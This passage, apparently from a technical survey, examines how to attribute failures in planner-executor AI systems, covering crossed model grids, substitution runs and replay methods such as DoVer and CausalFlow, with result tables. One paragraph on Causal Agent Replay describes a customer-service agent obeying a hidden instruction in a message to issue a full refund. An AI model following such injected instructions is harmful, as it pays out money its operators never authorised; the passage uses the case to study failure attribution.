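*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) found a similar weakness using pictures from other image models. A BLIP-based score had a correlation with human ratings of only 0.255 for left-right and above-below relations, compared with 0.610 for color. Another question-answering metric, VQAScore, reached 0.533 on spatial relations. Asking a model questions about a picture can therefore work, but a developer has to test the chosen judge on the kind of question it will be used for.

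The same kind of test would work for the report on electricity use. A developer could take a correct plan, move its years back by a decade and check that the score falls. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a metric that detects a reversed layout may miss smaller errors. In Gonuguntla's study, the detector still disagreed with the human majority on 19% of pictures. Random errors would mostly make the comparisons less precise, but if the detector made more errors when objects were close together, the comparisons would exaggerate the benefit of clean boxes.

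### How an earlier version reached the opposite conclusion

In an earlier version of the project, replacement plans made every score worse, typically by 4.9 points. Gonuguntla concluded at the time that the planning and drawing stages had adapted to each other, so the drawing stage could not use outside plans. A later audit found three problems.

In some of the replacement plans, the boxes had the right layout but a sentence described a different one. Such contradictions can reverse the layout, and in the later experiments they also led to duplicated and fused objects, including a cross between a man and a giraffe. The earlier experiment had therefore tested the effect of contradictory plans, not correct ones. Minimal repair risks the same contradictions because it changes the boxes but not the wording.

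The earlier version also relied partly on question-answering scores for spatial relations, which are unreliable for the reasons above, and it compared averages without pairing the prompts. With two separate groups of 300 pictures and a success rate near 75%, chance alone often produces differences of up to about seven points, so a loss of 4.9 points was weak evidence of a real decline.

With corrected plans, the detector and paired tests, the loss of 4.9 points became a gain of 13.3. The hardware and software had also changed, and Gonuguntla did not measure how much each problem had contributed. Still, when a supposedly correct plan makes the output worse in a substitution run, a developer should first check that the plan is consistent and that the metric can detect an improvement.

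### A larger model and a bias in phrasing

Gonuguntla repeated the main experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version of GoT-R1. The larger model followed its plans about as often as the smaller model (92%) but wrote better ones. 89.3% of its plans passed the strict check at the first attempt, compared with 76.3% for the smaller model. Its pictures were right 86.3% of the time.

With fewer bad plans to correct, checking and repair gained only about two points, which could be due to chance. Full replacement still gained 6.3 points. In this model family, larger models mainly plan better, and a developer who upgrades may find plan repair no longer worthwhile.

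The smaller model's planning errors follow a clear pattern. Gonuguntla had the model plan each layout from two equivalent descriptions, such as "a cat on the left of a dog" and "a dog on the right of a cat".

| Share of correct plans, by relation in the prompt | Left | Right | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 97.8% | 55.1% | 89.5% | 73.7% |
| Reworded prompts | 98.0% | 53.9% | 87.5% | 77.9% |

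The original prompts with "on the left of" led to a correct plan 98% of the time, but describing the same layouts with "on the right of" lowered this to 54%, so the objects themselves are not the problem. Gonuguntla attributes the drop to the model's tendency to put the first object mentioned at the top left. However, the rewording changes both the order of the objects and the relation word, so we cannot separate the effect of this tendency from difficulty with the word "right".

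*Order Is Not Layout* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the first explanation. It tested nine image models on prompts with no position words, such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing". The scores for text prompts imply that the first animal or object mentioned appeared on the left in about 76% to 96% of usable pictures, depending on the model. Models often followed the order of mention even when it contradicted the real layout, for example by putting the 3 on the left of a clock face when the prompt mentioned it before the 9. On such prompts, accuracy was between 14% and 28%, compared with 80% to 94% when the order of mention matched the real layout.

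A developer might avoid many of GoT-R1's planning faults by rewriting "a dog on the right of a cat" as "a cat on the left of a dog" before the model plans, although Gonuguntla did not test this.

The study covers only one model family, and its main experiments involve two objects and one relation at a time. A program can check such a plan by comparing two coordinates, which isn't possible for most plans.

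### Models that can plan but not draw

Other image models show the opposite weakness. *PlanViz* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on drawing workflow diagrams, web pages and routes on maps. In one exercise, it asked four models that handle both text and images to plan a flowchart for training a neural network, then draw it. Three wrote sensible steps, and the fourth, Janus-4o, did not produce a plan in the required form. None drew a usable chart.

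The paper illustrates this with example cases but does not report how often it happens. Its main results also show that planning matters. When Bagel, one of the models in the benchmark, reasoned in text before drawing routes, its correctness score rose from 0.07 to 0.42 out of 1, though it was still wrong more often than right.

The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol write code to produce the images. When the code ran successfully, its correctness scores were at least 0.99 for all three kinds of new image. The best image model scored 0.81 on routes. This gap fits the idea that drawing limits the image models, but GPT-5.6 Sol also did its own planning, so the comparison changed both the planning and the drawing.

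*UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more precise measurement. Its prompts require a model to work out what to draw, for example by calculating how many objects remain after a series of events. Bagel's reasoning reached the right answer in 93.4% of 500 cases, but its pictures were right far less often. Bagel ends its reasoning with a description of the intended picture, so the researchers could vary what the drawing stage received.

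| Text given to the drawing stage | Correct pictures |
|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 6.6% |
| Prompt, full reasoning and final description | 17.8% |
| Final description only | 62.6% |
| Correct description, checked by people | 69.6% |

Removing the prompt and the intermediate reasoning while keeping the same description raised accuracy by 44.8 points. This looks like a handoff fault, in which the drawing stage received a usable instruction along with text that interfered with it. Length was not the main cause, since repeating the description eight times lowered accuracy only to 56.6%. Replacing the model's description with a correct one raised accuracy by only another 7.0 points, and 30.4% of the pictures were still wrong. For Bagel, a developer should therefore repair the handoff first and the drawing second.

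Gonuguntla attributes apparent mismatches between reasoning and image in GoT-R1 largely to planning errors and poor metrics. That explanation doesn't fit Bagel, because its reasoning was usually right and the judge's agreement with human raters was 0.924. The same pattern appeared in a related model with two other judges. The difference more likely comes from the models and tasks. GoT-R1 had learned to draw objects inside boxes, while Bagel had to produce exact counts, arrangements and lettering from ordinary-language descriptions.

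Many studies only compare a model's pictures with reasoning switched on and off, which is weaker evidence. In *Thinking in Pictures* (2026), reasoning in text first raised scores out of 100 from 33.6 to 39.7 for Bagel and from 59.1 to 66.5 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, but it did not significantly help a system based on Qwen-Image-Edit. Even a clear gain doesn't show that the model followed its reasoning as a plan. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) therefore also tests models with the reasoning replaced by filler of the same length. Gonuguntla's box swap is stricter still, because it predicts how the picture should change if the model is following the plan.

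A study can also test drawing before reasoning. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) tests models that have to write out their reasoning inside an image. It first had each model copy passages of 64 to 512 words and excluded models that could not produce clear text. A wrong answer from one of the remaining models is therefore less likely to be a spelling or lettering error.

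*Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a separate language model rewrites the prompt before an image generator draws. This arrangement is much closer to an orchestrator and a specialist than GoT-R1 is. Each task was a card with a printed question and an empty box for the answer. The image generator Qwen-Image-2.1 filled in the right answer 86.0% of the time with the rewritten prompt, but 0% of the time when the researchers deleted only the answer from that prompt. The generator had contributed no reasoning, so it could not have repaired a plan that lacked the answer.

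Chu and colleagues also put the right answer directly into the prompts of models that handle both text and images. SenseNova then completed 99.7% of the cards correctly, Emu3.5 27.0% and Bagel 13.3%. A wrong card from SenseNova would therefore suggest that the plan was wrong, but one from Bagel would be little evidence of that, since Bagel usually fails even when given the right answer.

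## Exchanging models between the planning and execution roles

Substitution requires somebody to write a correct plan for every task. A developer can avoid that work by exchanging whole models. If the illustrated reports improve when a different orchestrator plans them, but hardly change when a different chart generator draws the charts, the choice of orchestrator matters more for those reports. The comparison is also practical because it involves models the developer could install. Most of the studies below call the two roles planner and executor.

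### Running every planner with every executor

Exchanging one model at a time can mislead, because the result may depend on the model in the other role. A crossed design avoids this by running every planner with every executor on the same tasks. Suppose two planners and two executors achieve these success rates, in percent:

| | Strong executor | Weak executor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong planner** | 80 | 70 | 75 |
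| **Weak planner** | 45 | 40 | 42.5 |
| **Average** | 62.5 | 55 | 58.75 |

Replacing the weak planner with the strong one adds 32.5 points on average, and replacing the weak executor with the strong one adds 7.5. The strong executor adds 10 points under the strong planner but 5 under the weak one.

The general formula for any pair is:

score = average + planner effect + executor effect + interaction

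- The average is the mean over all the pairs, here 58.75.
- The planner effect is the distance between that average and the planner's own mean across all executors. It is +16.25 for the strong planner and −16.25 for the weak one, which gives the gap of 32.5 points.
- The executor effect is the same thing for an executor, here +3.75 or −3.75.
- The interaction is whatever remains for a particular pair. For the two strong models, the first three terms add up to 78.75 and the actual score is 80, so the interaction is +1.25.

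*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) applies this formula to models and harnesses, the software that controls what a model sees and which tools it can call. It adds a term for the variation between repeated runs of the same model and harness, because without repeated runs nobody can distinguish an interaction from chance. In its tests on medical tasks, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

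An interaction can appear even when no two models particularly suit each other. If success is roughly the product a × b, a better executor raises it by a constant percentage, which adds more points under a better planner. In the example, the strong executor raises the score by 14% under one planner and 12.5% under the other, and multiplication alone would produce about 4.3 points of the 5-point interaction. Other interactions come from a poor match. If one executor cannot read one planner's format, only that pair scores badly, and the interaction reveals a handoff fault.

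Errors are harder to attribute when an experiment leaves out some pairings of planner and executor. In the search system of *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a planner splits a question into smaller searches and sub-agents carry them out. With the small model Qwen3-1.7B in both roles, 27.9% of answers were exactly correct. Replacing the planner with the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised this to 39.2%, and replacing the sub-agents as well added only 2.6 points. Both upgrades replace the same small model with the same large one, so the comparison favors upgrading the planner. But the runs do not include a small planner with large sub-agents, which might have coped with badly divided questions.

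The design can include more roles, but this requires more runs. *EO-Agents* (2026) tests two models in all eight possible assignments to three roles. One role is the judge that scores the output, which makes it possible to check how far a score depends on the model that gave it. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* reduces the results from such a set of assignments to one value per role. On algebra tasks, its values for planning, reasoning and action correlated at 0.81, 0.77 and 0.67 with a language model's ratings of the work in each role.

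### Weak planners and weak executors

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 planner-executor pairs from four model families on 84 tasks involving banking, Slack, travel, calendars and email. The planner writes a list of steps that names each tool and its inputs, and the executor has instructions to follow it exactly.

The researchers conclude that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor. For example, when Gemini 2.0 Flash executed plans from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pair completed 48.6% of tasks. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was the planner, its pairs completed at most 33.8%, even with a better executor. The 23 pairs do not cover every combination of models, but they include several complete two-by-two comparisons, from which we can calculate the effect of changing the model in each role. A positive number means that the first model did better in that role.

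| Models compared | Difference as planner | Difference as executor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash | +20.9 | +13.9 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | +17.8 | −5.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 | −0.2 | +3.0 |

The conclusion depends heavily on two weak planners, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 nano. Between the DeepSeek models, neither difference clearly exceeds the spread between repeated runs. Replacing GPT-5 mini with the full GPT-5 as planner made almost no difference (71.0% and 70.9%, averaged over two executors). In these tasks, planning errors do a lot of harm when the planner is poor, but above a certain level a better planner improves results only slightly.

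The Gemini models also show a large interaction between planner and executor. Upgrading the executor added 23.5 points under the better planner and only 4.2 under the worse one. The relative gains also differed, at 58% and 14%, so multiplying the two stages' success rates cannot explain the interaction. Perhaps Gemini 2.0 Flash plans correctly mainly on easy tasks, which either executor can complete.

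### Giving every planner the same executor

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (Ekne, 2026), four models played Risk, a board game about conquering territories, under time limits. Each model made its own plans and moves, and the first to control 65% of the territories won. Over 32 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20, GPT-5.1 won six, Claude Opus 4.7 won four and Kimi K2.6 won two. Equally strong players would produce such an uneven result only about 15 times in a million.

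Ekne then had a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, make the moves for all four planners. In another 32 games, Claude won ten as planner, Gemini and OpenAI's model won eight each, and Kimi won six. Equally strong planners would produce a spread at least this wide about 82% of the time.

Gemini's drop from 20 wins to eight is too large to attribute to chance. It suggests that much of Gemini's original lead came from how it played its turns. In the first set of games, Gemini made at least six conquests in 38.7% of its turns, compared with 23.4% to 28.9% for the other models. In the same games, 58.5% of its plans mentioned the final goal, compared with at most 3.1% for any other model. If its plans kept mentioning the goal in the second set, this gave it no visible advantage.

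A high p-value means that the results are compatible with equal planners, but they are also compatible with quite unequal ones. Claude's ten wins are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 16% to 50%. If one planner really won 40% of games and the others 20% each, a test on 32 games at the usual 5% threshold would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

The planners also shared only one executor, Gemini 3 Flash. It may have been unable to carry out the more ambitious plans or have silently repaired the weaker ones, and either would make the planners look more alike. OpenAI's model also changed from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 between the two sets of games, so the planners were not exactly the same in both.

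### When the executor matters more

A complete grid for questions about clinical trials gives the opposite ranking of the two roles. It comes from *SCOPE*, a 2026 system unrelated to the manager-and-employee system of the same name. A typical question is which drugs patients received in addition to the cancer drug pembrolizumab. The executor selects the relevant rows of a table. The planner decides which column contains the evidence and how to derive the answer from it, and the executor then writes an answer for each row.

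Three models each served as both planner and executor on 1,500 questions. The scores are F1 out of 100, which falls when the system misses correct answers or adds wrong ones.

| | Qwen3 plans | Llama 3.3 plans | GPT-OSS plans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS executes** | 75.1 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| **Llama 3.3 executes** | 71.4 | 70.9 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| **Qwen3 executes** | 63.2 | 62.5 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
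| **Average** | 69.9 | 69.5 | 67.3 | |

The executors' averages differed by up to 13.1 points, and the planners' by only 2.6. GPT-OSS was the best executor and the worst planner, while Qwen3 was the best planner and the worst executor, so a developer could not use a general ranking of these models to decide which role to give each one.

In *SCOPE*, the choice of planner mattered least with the best executor, changing the score by 0.8 points when GPT-OSS executed and by 3.6 when Qwen3 did. In *PEAR*'s Gemini comparison, the choice of planner mattered more with a better executor. The executor's instructions probably explain part of the difference. An executor in *SCOPE* receives the question along with the plan and uses the planner's rules "when helpful", so a good executor can make up for a poor plan.

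*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested every pairing of three models as planner and executor on 158 hard web tasks, and mixed pairs generally did better than one model in both roles. If the planner's and executor's effects simply add, mixed and same-model pairs have the same average across a complete grid, so an average advantage for mixed pairs would be an interaction between the two roles. The clinical-trial grid has no such advantage, with same-model pairs averaging 69.5 and mixed pairs 68.6.

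### Upgrading one module at a time

*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated household robot with two levels of planning. A high-level planner divides a chore into goals. A low-level planner locates the objects and breaks each goal into smaller steps, which an executor translates into commands. A critic checks for errors and can trigger replanning. Every module first used the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, and the researchers then upgraded one module at a time to the 32-billion-parameter version.

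| Module upgraded | Required object states achieved | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 2.8% |
| High-level planner | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| Low-level planner | 42.8% | 7.5% |
| Executor | 27.1% | 4.7% |
| Critic | 28.5% | 6.5% |
| All | 51.2% | 15.0% |

The low-level planner accounts for most of the improvement in object states. On that measure, the gains from upgrading each of the four modules separately add up to 26.7 points, the same as the gain from upgrading them all together. For whole tasks, the separate gains add up to 10.3 points, less than the joint gain of 12.2. Upgrading one module at a time takes fewer runs than testing every combination, but it measures each upgrade only alongside the weaker versions of the other modules, so it cannot show which modules depend on one another.

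The robot needs its high-level planner, even though the smaller model seems to do the job almost as well as the larger one. When the researchers removed the planner from the system with 32-billion-parameter models, the share of object states achieved fell from 51.2% to 32.6%. Exchanging models measures the benefit of a better model in a role, which can be small even when the role is essential.

A language model judge classified the failures from the logs and gave yet another ranking, attributing 46.3% to execution, 27.7% to planning and 26.0% to perception or memory. But upgrading the executor added only 2.6 points. The larger model may repeat many of the smaller one's execution errors, or the judge may have counted the low-level planner's poor steps as execution errors. Either way, a count of failures by stage, like the one for LLMCompiler, does not reliably show which upgrade will help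 most.

### A planner that proposes an answer

In Barrak's chain of planner, executor and critic, the planner proposes an answer rather than a plan. Its error rate varied greatly with both the model and the task:

| Planner | AGIEval (exam questions) | PythonIO (programming) | LogiQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% |

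Barrak concludes that the planner influences the result most. However, the later stages corrected many of its errors. GPT-4o's first answer was wrong in 213 of 526 AGIEval runs, but those runs ended with about 84 wrong answers.

The model exchanges also give the conclusion little support. The study ran eight of the 27 possible assignments of models to roles, and only one pair of these differs in the planner alone. With Gemini in the other two roles, replacing Claude with Gemini as planner raised final accuracy by 3.1 points on AGIEval, 0.8 on PythonIO and 1.8 on LogiQA. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude as executor, with Claude in the other two roles, had a similar effect. It raised accuracy by 3.0 points on AGIEval and 0.8 on PythonIO, and lowered it slightly on LogiQA.

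The rule for assigning errors also favors the conclusion. When all three stages answer wrongly, the rule assigns the error to the planner because it answered first. But the question may have been too hard for all three models, and the later stages might have replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one.

### Why the studies disagree

The effects measured in a crossed design depend on which models are in the grid. A grid with one very weak planner and several similar executors will show a large planner effect, and a different selection of models could make the executor effect larger than the planner effect. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, combined orchestrators of 8 and 32 billion parameters with sub-agents of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion. They tested these combinations on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools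 such as web search.

| 8-billion orchestrator | 1.7-billion sub-agents | 8-billion sub-agents | 32-billion sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explicit reasoning | 7.9% | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| With explicit reasoning | 23.0% | 23.0% | 23.6% |

Once the orchestrator reasoned before acting, the size of the sub-agents hardly mattered. Żywot and colleagues conclude that planning limits such systems more than execution does. But the 32-billion-parameter orchestrator scored only 21.2% to 23.6% when all the models reasoned, so a study that varied only model size, with reasoning always on, would have found little effect in either role.

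Reasoning also cut the orchestrator's average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1 per question, which left the sub-agents less work and a better sub-agent less to improve. The effect of a better model also depends on how difficult its role is. An executor in *PEAR* calls simulated tools that the plan has already named, whereas the web agents that failed mainly in execution had to operate live websites. Barrak's best and worst planners differed in error rate by 33 percentage points on exam questions but by only 10 on programming questions, so the same exchange of models can have very different effects on two tasks.

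The studies also draw the boundary between the roles in different places. The planner in *PEAR* chooses the tools and their inputs. In the clinical-trial system, the executor selects the rows before the planner sees them, so some of the executor's large effect may come from a decision that other systems would assign to the planner. For the household robot, the same measurements imply that planning matters most if we count the low-level planner as part of planning, but that execution matters most if we count it as part of the specialist that receives the high-level goals.

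*OptAgent* (2026) deliberately varied how much of the planning the orchestrator did. It tested all 25 orchestrator-specialist pairings of five models on requests about energy use in buildings, such as simulating a more efficient cooling system. In two of its three modes, the orchestrator specifies the tools and their inputs. In the third, it sets only goals, and the specialists choose the tools. The specialists used about 146% more tokens in that mode because they had taken over part of the planning.

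The researchers conclude that the orchestrator matters most. However, their score measures whether the system chose the expected agents, tools, order of steps and inputs, and the orchestrator makes most of those choices in the two centralized modes. A score based on the quality of the finished energy analysis might give the specialists more weight. Before applying these results to another system, a developer should check which model makes each decision and which decisions affect the score.

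### Averages and single failures

A crossed design explains average performance, but it cannot identify the cause of any single failure. In the two-by-two example, the strongest pair fails on 20% of tasks. The large planner effect shows how much worse the results become with the weak planner, but all of the strongest pair's failures could still be execution faults.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If a new orchestrator corrects ten reports and spoils ten others, its measured effect is zero even though it changed twenty results. Comparing scores task by task reveals these changes, but any one of them may be due to chance, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A new orchestrator also tends to change many parts of a plan at once, such as the years, the wording and the order of the steps. To find out whether the wrong years ruined a particular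 chart, a developer has to return to that run and change only the years.

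## Re-running a single failure from a chosen step

When the report on electricity use contains a chart for the wrong years, a developer can restore the system to its state just before the orchestrator wrote the plan, change the years and let the run continue. Researchers call this replay. Replay can test an explanation of one recorded failure, whereas a substitution run measures an average effect over many tasks.

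The restored state has to include files and web pages as well as messages. Suppose the developer tries to correct the chart instead of the plan by editing the log to show that the chart generator returned the right image. If the wrong image is still in the folder, the next stage will put it in the report. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that an error may change the system's surroundings as well as its history. To measure the error's full effect, the developer has to restart from before the error or correct both the history and the surroundings.

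### What each outcome means

| Change to the restored run | What it suggests if the report is now good |
|---|---|
| None | Chance played a part in the failure, so one successful replay proves little |
| The plan's content, such as the years | Planning fault, if the orchestrator had the information to get it right |
| The instruction's wording or format, with the same content | Handoff fault |
| The specialist's result, replaced by a proper execution of the original instruction | Execution fault |
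| Both the plan and its execution, when neither change works alone | Planning and execution faults together |

In the fourth row, as in a substitution run, the new chart must follow the instruction the chart generator received, even if the years in that instruction are wrong.

The second row has an exception. A new plan may fix the report only because it avoids a weak specialist. For example, it may call for a bar chart in place of a shaded map that the chart generator garbles. A second replay can check for this by keeping the original plan and inserting a well-drawn map. If that report is also good, the original plan was workable and the chart generator was at fault.

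### Testing hypotheses with DoVer

DoVer, which Ma and colleagues introduced in December 2025, automates part of this process for systems with an orchestrator. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits the log wherever the orchestrator makes a new plan. Each piece, or trial, contains one plan and its execution.
2. For each trial, the model names a suspected agent and step and gives a reason.
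3. The model turns this hypothesis into an edit, which changes either the plan or the orchestrator's instruction to a specialist.
4. The system returns to its saved state before the suspected step, applies the edit and continues. It does this three times for each edit.

Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures for their experiments because published logs usually contain only the agents' messages, not the saved states. They ran Magentic-One on web research tasks from AssistantBench and questions from GAIA, and a different agent system on math problems from GSMPlus.

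| Tasks | Edited trials | Re-runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% |

Ma and colleagues summarize these results by saying that DoVer recovers 18% to 28% of failures with Magentic-One and 49% with the other system. These are percentages of trials, not tasks, and each failed GAIA task in the all-levels set had about four trials on average. The 49% also excludes 73 of the 214 failed mathematical problems, for which DoVer proposed no edit.

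DoVer then confirms a hypothesis if at least two of its three re-runs succeed. If fewer succeed, but the agents carried out the edit in at least two, the verdict depends on how much further the runs got. An improvement of more than 20% of the task's milestones partly confirms the hypothesis, and a smaller one refutes it. All other cases are inconclusive. A language model counts the milestones and determines whether the agents carried out the edit.

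| Tasks | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

DoVer confirmed or refuted between 29% and 59% of its hypotheses. Some of the confirmations may be due to chance. If a trial had a 20% chance of succeeding without any useful change, at least two of three re-runs would succeed about 10% of the time. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that critique and revise the final answer, and neither rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks. But those methods act at the end of a run, so their results don't show how often a trial would succeed if it restarted at the suspected step without a change.

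Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a somewhat better comparison in *Repair or Resample?*. They collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems, reconstructed each run up to a suspicious step and made one targeted change there. This repaired 20.15% of the failures. Restarting the whole task up to three times repaired at most 6.90%, even with feedback on the failed answer. Targeted changes evidently do more than give the system another attempt, but this comparison doesn't show that the chosen step was a better place to make the change than any other.

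### When an edit fails

DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages, so a failed edit does not by itself prove that a specialist was at fault. The hypothesis may have been wrong, or the edit may have been a poor test of it. When Ma and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B propose the edits for GAIA tasks, the success rate was 11.3%, compared with 17.6% for GPT-4o.

In one run, the task was to find when a train was due to arrive in Pompano Beach, Florida. DoVer's hypothesis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. The edit was an instruction to open the file. The agent followed it, and the run still failed. Ma and colleagues reasonably count this hypothesis as refuted. In other cases, though, a failed re-run may show only that the particular edit didn't work, and a different edit at the same step could have succeeded.

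Another task required a paper linked at the bottom of a web article. The orchestrator had never activated the browsing agent, so DoVer instructed that agent to go straight to the bottom of the page. The agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one screen. The verdict was inconclusive because the agent had not carried out the instruction.

Ma and colleagues then gave the browsing agent a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files. With these changes, DoVer's edits solved this task and two others that had been inconclusive. This is much better evidence that the browsing agent was weak than the failed edits were, because the same kind of edit worked once the agent had improved. To find out whether the orchestrator had also been at fault, a developer could run its original messages with the improved agent.

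### Trying several replacements for each step

DoVer tests one suspected step in each trial. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, instead test nearly every step in the run of a single agent. A language model proposes K replacements for a step, with K = 3 in the main experiments. If V(i, k) is 1 when the run succeeds with replacement k at step i, and 0 when it fails, the step's responsibility score is:

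R(i) = the largest of V(i, 1), ..., V(i, K)

The score is 1 if any replacement turns the failure into a success. CausalFlow then chooses the successful replacement that changes the fewest words, which makes it less likely that the replacement contains a whole new solution.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). The table compares its repair rates with those of two methods that revise the answer without locating a faulty step. Self-Refine critiques and rewrites the answer, and Self-Reflection diagnoses the error before answering again.

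| Tasks | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| Short Python programs | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| Hard web questions | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| Medical web questions | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

Both simpler methods repaired more failures on the Python programs than CausalFlow did. A developer who only wants a working program should probably have the model rewrite it, but a rewrite doesn't show which step was wrong.

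The other results are weaker evidence because, for both kinds of web question, CausalFlow had a language model predict whether the changed run would have succeeded instead of re-running the agent. These repairs therefore depend on a model's judgment, much like attribution from a log. The paper is inconsistent about whether this also applies to the arithmetic problems. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each set of web questions and found that about 9 in 10 were correct.

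The model that proposed the replacements also received the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on the hard web questions and by 6 points on the medical ones. The rate on the hard web questions was only 21.9% with the answer, so having it may account for nearly all those repairs.

On arithmetic problems, CausalFlow required the agent to record its work as a series of labeled steps, which lowered the agent's accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%. CausalFlow's repairs brought accuracy back to 88.1%, so they may have mostly fixed failures that the record-keeping had caused.

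A step can also score 1 by chance. If each replacement has a 10% chance of succeeding for reasons unrelated to the step, a step with three replacements will score 1 about 27% of the time, and a run of ten such steps will have two or three that score 1 on average. A score of 0 isn't conclusive either, because all three replacements may have been bad.

Even a genuine repair may not show where the run went wrong. If the plan names the wrong years, correcting the plan will fix the report, but so will replacing the chart at a later step. Both steps would score 1. Bonagiri and colleagues found that most repaired runs had only one or two steps with this score, so the developer usually has few steps to check.

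*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a replay to revise the original diagnosis. It identifies a suspected step, writes a correction specific to that error and replays the run. If the outcome changes, it uses the difference between the two runs as evidence for its final attribution. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model, especially in runs with structured tool calls.

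Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that REFLECT's experiments also include corrections at the wrong step. This is a useful check, because advice that helps wherever it appears is little evidence of where the error was. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, illustrates the problem with 30 failed household tasks in a text environment. The procedure chose a step, tried four alternative actions there and kept the best. When it used a measure of the agent's confidence to choose the step, the alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than repeating the original action. But it succeeded only 3.3 points more often than an alternative at a randomly chosen step, a difference that chance could explain. The repairs show that better actions were available, but not that the runs had gone wrong at the chosen steps.

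### Redrawing a decision

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that keeps the recorded steps before a chosen point and has the same model make the next decision again with the same information. The run then continues normally. The method repeats this many times and compares the share of runs that fail with the outcome of the recorded run.

Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call pays out the money, but it only carries out the decision made in the step before. Re-running from that decision might lead the agent to refuse, but re-running from the confirmation would not change the refund.

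An irrelevant early step can appear important. Suppose the orchestrator first chooses a title for the electricity report and then writes the plan, which has the wrong years 30% of the time. The chart generator always follows the plan, and in the recorded run the plan had the wrong years.

| First step redrawn | Steps kept as recorded | Runs that fail | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | None | 30% | 70 points |
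| Plan | Title | 30% | 70 points |
| Chart | Title and plan | 100% | 0 points |

The title seems to matter as much as the plan because re-running from the title also re-runs the plan. Shah therefore chooses the latest step with a clear effect, meaning one whose confidence interval excludes zero. In this example, that step is the plan, and redrawing decisions after it no longer rescues the run. Shah tested the rule on a synthetic three-step process in which the middle step determined the outcome, and it correctly selected that step.

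### A wrong plan that the system can still rescue

The rule works less well when a later stage can repair a bad plan. Suppose the chart generator also receives the user's request and corrects wrong years half the time, but didn't correct them in the recorded run.

| Steps kept as recorded | Runs that fail when the rest runs again |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Title | 15% |
| Title and wrong plan | 50% |
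| Title, wrong plan and wrong chart | 100% |

Redrawing the chart now reduces the failure rate from 100% to 50%, so the chart is the latest step with a clear effect. The rule therefore selects the chart generator, even though it followed the plan exactly. The rule usefully identifies the last good opportunity to correct the run, but the error began in the plan.

The four failure rates are more informative than the rule. The wrong plan raised the risk of failure from 15% to 50%, and the uncorrected chart raised it from 50% to 100%. Reporting both increases would show the developer two places to intervene.

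Which step the rule selects can also depend on the number of re-runs. Suppose the chart generator corrects wrong years only 5% of the time. In 20 re-runs of the chart, about one would succeed, which is too few to show a clear effect, so the rule would select the plan. In 1,000 re-runs, about 50 would succeed, and the rule would select the chart. Requiring the effect to meet a minimum size, as well as be clear, would reduce this problem.

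Many real failures may not have a clear turning point. *Before the Fall* (2026) compares the risk of failure partway through a run with the risk at the start, using agents based on small models that handle calendars, refunds, emails and inventories. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a turning point during the run, five were failures from the start, and seven were too unstable to classify.

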